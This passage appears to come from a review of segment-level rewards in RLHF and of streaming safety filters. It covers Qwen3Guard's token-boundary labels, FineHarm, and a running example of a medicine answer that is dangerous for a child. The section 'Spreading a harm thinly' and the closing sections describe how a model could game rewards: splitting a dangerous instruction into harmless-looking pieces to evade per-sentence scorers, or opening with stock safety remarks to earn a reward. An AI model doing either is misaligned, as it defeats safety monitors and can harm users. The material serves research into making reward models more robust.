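The method needs a scorer that can judge unfinished text, and ordinary reward models can't. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven of them on pairs of responses. They picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time when they saw only the first half of each, compared with 84% to 94% when they saw the full text. Developers train these models only on the final score, so the earlier scores are mostly noise. Training the earlier scores to predict the final one raised the largest model's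 accuracy on half-responses from 60% to 89%. But a score trained this way predicts how the response will turn out, so a sentence can lose points for a harm that hasn't appeared yet.

### Segment rewards without segment ratings

Human ratings of segments are expensive, and most later work doesn't use them. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, learned segment rewards from ordinary comparisons of whole responses. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their software starts a new segment wherever the language model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, since words in the middle of a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The reward model scores each segment and averages the scores to rate the response. Training adjusts the segment scores until the responses that people preferred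 have the higher averages. Comparisons of clips can similarly train a model to identify bad moments in a robot's behavior.

The researchers then used these rewards to train a small language model. An AI judge compared its answers with those of a reference model:

| What received a reward | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 18.9% | 1,473 |
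| Whole response | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 1,940 |

Smaller units didn't always help. The sentence version, which also split text at commas and colons, did slightly worse than the whole-response version after adjustment for length. The tests measured general helpfulness, not safety.

Averaging segment scores would be a poor choice for learning about rare harms. If one segment in 120 is dangerous, its score barely moves the average, so training does little to make the reward model score that segment correctly. Yin and colleagues chose averaging after looking at their data and say that other data may need a different rule. For safety, the worst segment's score would be a more natural starting point.

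*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary reward model and divides its single score among the sentences of a response. The method measures how much each sentence matters by replacing it with alternatives and recording how the score for the whole response changes. It then assigns each sentence a share, so that the shares add up to the original score, and divides each share among the sentence's tokens.

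The researchers argue that rewards should match the units in which people judge text, because dividing a noisy score too finely amplifies the noise. In their tests, dividing the reward only among tokens was more likely to destabilize early training than dividing it among sentences. In comparisons scored by an AI judge, the full method beat ordinary whole-response training 53% of the time and lost 36.5% of the time.

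Replacing one sentence at a time could work better for the fever answer than scoring the text as it grows. Correcting the dose in segment 4 or deleting "the same amount" from segment 9 would each make the answer safe, so both sentences should affect the score. But this works only if the reward model detects the danger and the software tries the right replacements.

Another problem is that every share of the score has the same sign as the total. A good overall score for the fever answer also rewards the dangerous sentence, and a bad one penalizes the sound advice about fluids. A person who rates segments can instead approve 11 and reject one.

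### How safety filters get their labels

Companies also use segment labels to train filters that stop a response while a model is still writing it. Qwen (2025), the team behind a family of Chinese language models, wanted such a filter to judge every token, but had labels only for whole responses. For each unsafe response, its software finds the token where the trouble starts:

1. It cuts the response off after each token and has several language models write different endings.
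2. A version of the filter that judges complete responses, Qwen3Guard-Gen, checks every ending. The cut-off text fails if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial.
3. A larger model then judges the cut-off text alone, without guessing what comes next. This step is necessary because some models write harmful endings to harmless openings.
4. The first token at which both checks fail becomes the boundary. That token and everything after it get the label of the whole response.

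In the fever answer, the boundary should fall in segment 9. Segments 10 to 12 would then also count as unsafe, even if they contain only good advice or a correction. These labels suit a filter that stops the response at the boundary. Using them as segment ratings for training would be a mistake, because it would penalize good advice for following bad advice.

To check where the filter intervenes, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each response. In about 86% of 813 cases, the first token the filter flagged was in that sentence. Qwen used sentences rather than tokens because people often disagree about single tokens. Qwen also removed the responses on which annotators disagreed, so the test leaves out the hardest cases.

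In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a similar filter, the streaming content monitor, and a dataset called FineHarm to train it. They had a language model split each response into sentences and label each sentence harmful or harmless. Every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counted as a harmful word. They kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was labeled harmful, and a harmless response only if none was.

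This filtering reduced the harmful responses from 14,064 to 12,837 and the harmless ones from 29,564 to 16,245. If the filtering explains the whole reduction, about 9% of the harmful responses had no flagged sentences, and 45% of the harmless ones had at least one. The 45% is probably another case of false alarms adding up. The harmless responses that remained averaged about ten sentences, and a false-alarm rate of 6% per sentence would be enough to flag 45% of responses that long.

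The discarded 9% are a bigger concern. Some probably had the wrong label for the whole response, but the group would also include any response that was harmful only because of how its sentences combined. The monitor never trained on these responses, and its test set came from the same filtered data. It scored a macro F1 above 0.95 on that test set after reading an average of 18% of each response, but this doesn't show whether it would catch the fever answer. In the harmful responses in that data, 46% of sentences were harmful. The fever answer has about 120 sentences, and only the one in segment 9 that gives the child "the same amount" would count as harmful.

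Li and colleagues also tried using the monitor's word scores to train a language model to be safer. An AI judge rated its answers from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less harmful answers. Training on word scores produced a score of 7.2 for emotional harm, compared with 2.6 for training on whole responses. But for physical harm it produced only 3.9, the same as before any training, compared with 5.7 for training on whole responses. The researchers call this test preliminary.

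### What is lost without human ratings

If no person rates segments, nobody can tell whether the segment labels are right. Yin et al. and Chen et al. judge their methods mainly by the quality of the trained model's answers. But a model's answers can improve on average even if the rewards used to train it were wrong for rare, dangerous sentences.

Automatic labels also miss whatever errors their source misses. If the model that judges whole responses doesn't detect that an adult dose can harm a child, splitting its score among sentences won't reveal the error. A pharmacist who marks segment 9 adds information that wasn't in the whole-response label.

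Results from mathematics give a rough idea of how much detailed labels can help, because mathematical mistakes are easier to verify. Nikulkov compared how well models found errors in worked solutions. The best model trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9, while one trained on labels for each step scored 78.3. The second model was also about nine times larger, so the labels don't explain the entire difference.

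A team that can't have people rate every segment could have them rate a random sample, including segments that the software marked safe. Checking only the flagged segments would reveal false alarms but not the problems the software missed. The raters should see the whole output, or they may miss the same problems the software does.

### Spreading a harm thinly

Training against segment scores could also change what harmful outputs look like. Suppose a scorer judges each sentence alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalizes any sentence above 0.5. A model could then avoid the penalty for a dangerous instruction that scores 1.0 in one sentence by spreading it over five sentences that score 0.2 each.

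The model wouldn't need to plan this, because training favors whatever earns more reward. But something else has to reward the harmful content, or the model could leave it out. A reward for helpfulness might do that when a user asks for something dangerous. The model would then earn the most reward by giving the user what they want in pieces that each look harmless, as the pieces of the fever answer do.

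Basing rewards on changes in a whole-output score removes this incentive, as long as the scorer understands the complete text. If each of five sentences raises the harm score by 0.2, the penalties add up to 1.0, the same as for one sentence that raises it by 1.0. The model also gains nothing overall by adding a harm and then retracting it.

None of the experiments in this section tested whether models learn to spread harm, but they do show models exploiting gaps in the reward. Wu and colleagues' model copied whole passages when the reward did not penalize irrelevance. In Yin and colleagues' tests, sentence rewards produced the longest answers, while scoring segments with an ordinary whole-response reward model cut the average length to 691 characters and made answers worse than before training.

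Recent safety training creates similar opportunities for models to game the reward. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that a model needed segment rewards to learn to consider harmful readings of a request in its reasoning and still end with a safe answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a model more reward the earlier its reasoning recognizes a harmful request. An AI judge looks for the first sentence that does so. A model could earn that reward by starting with a stock remark about safety, so it is important that the paper combines the reward with others.

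A separate score for the whole output can close some of these gaps, but only if segment rewards can't outweigh it. Under Wu and colleagues' weights, one extra correct sentence adds 0.5 to the reward, which more than offsets a whole-output penalty of 0.3. Qwen's safety training avoids this by giving an unsafe response a reward of −10 or lower, however helpful it is.

That rule still depends on the judge. After this training, one AI judge rated 98.1% of the model's responses safe and another rated 86.5% safe. If the judge that sets the reward doesn't connect segments 4 and 9, the fever answer wouldn't receive the −10 and could earn a high reward for being helpful.
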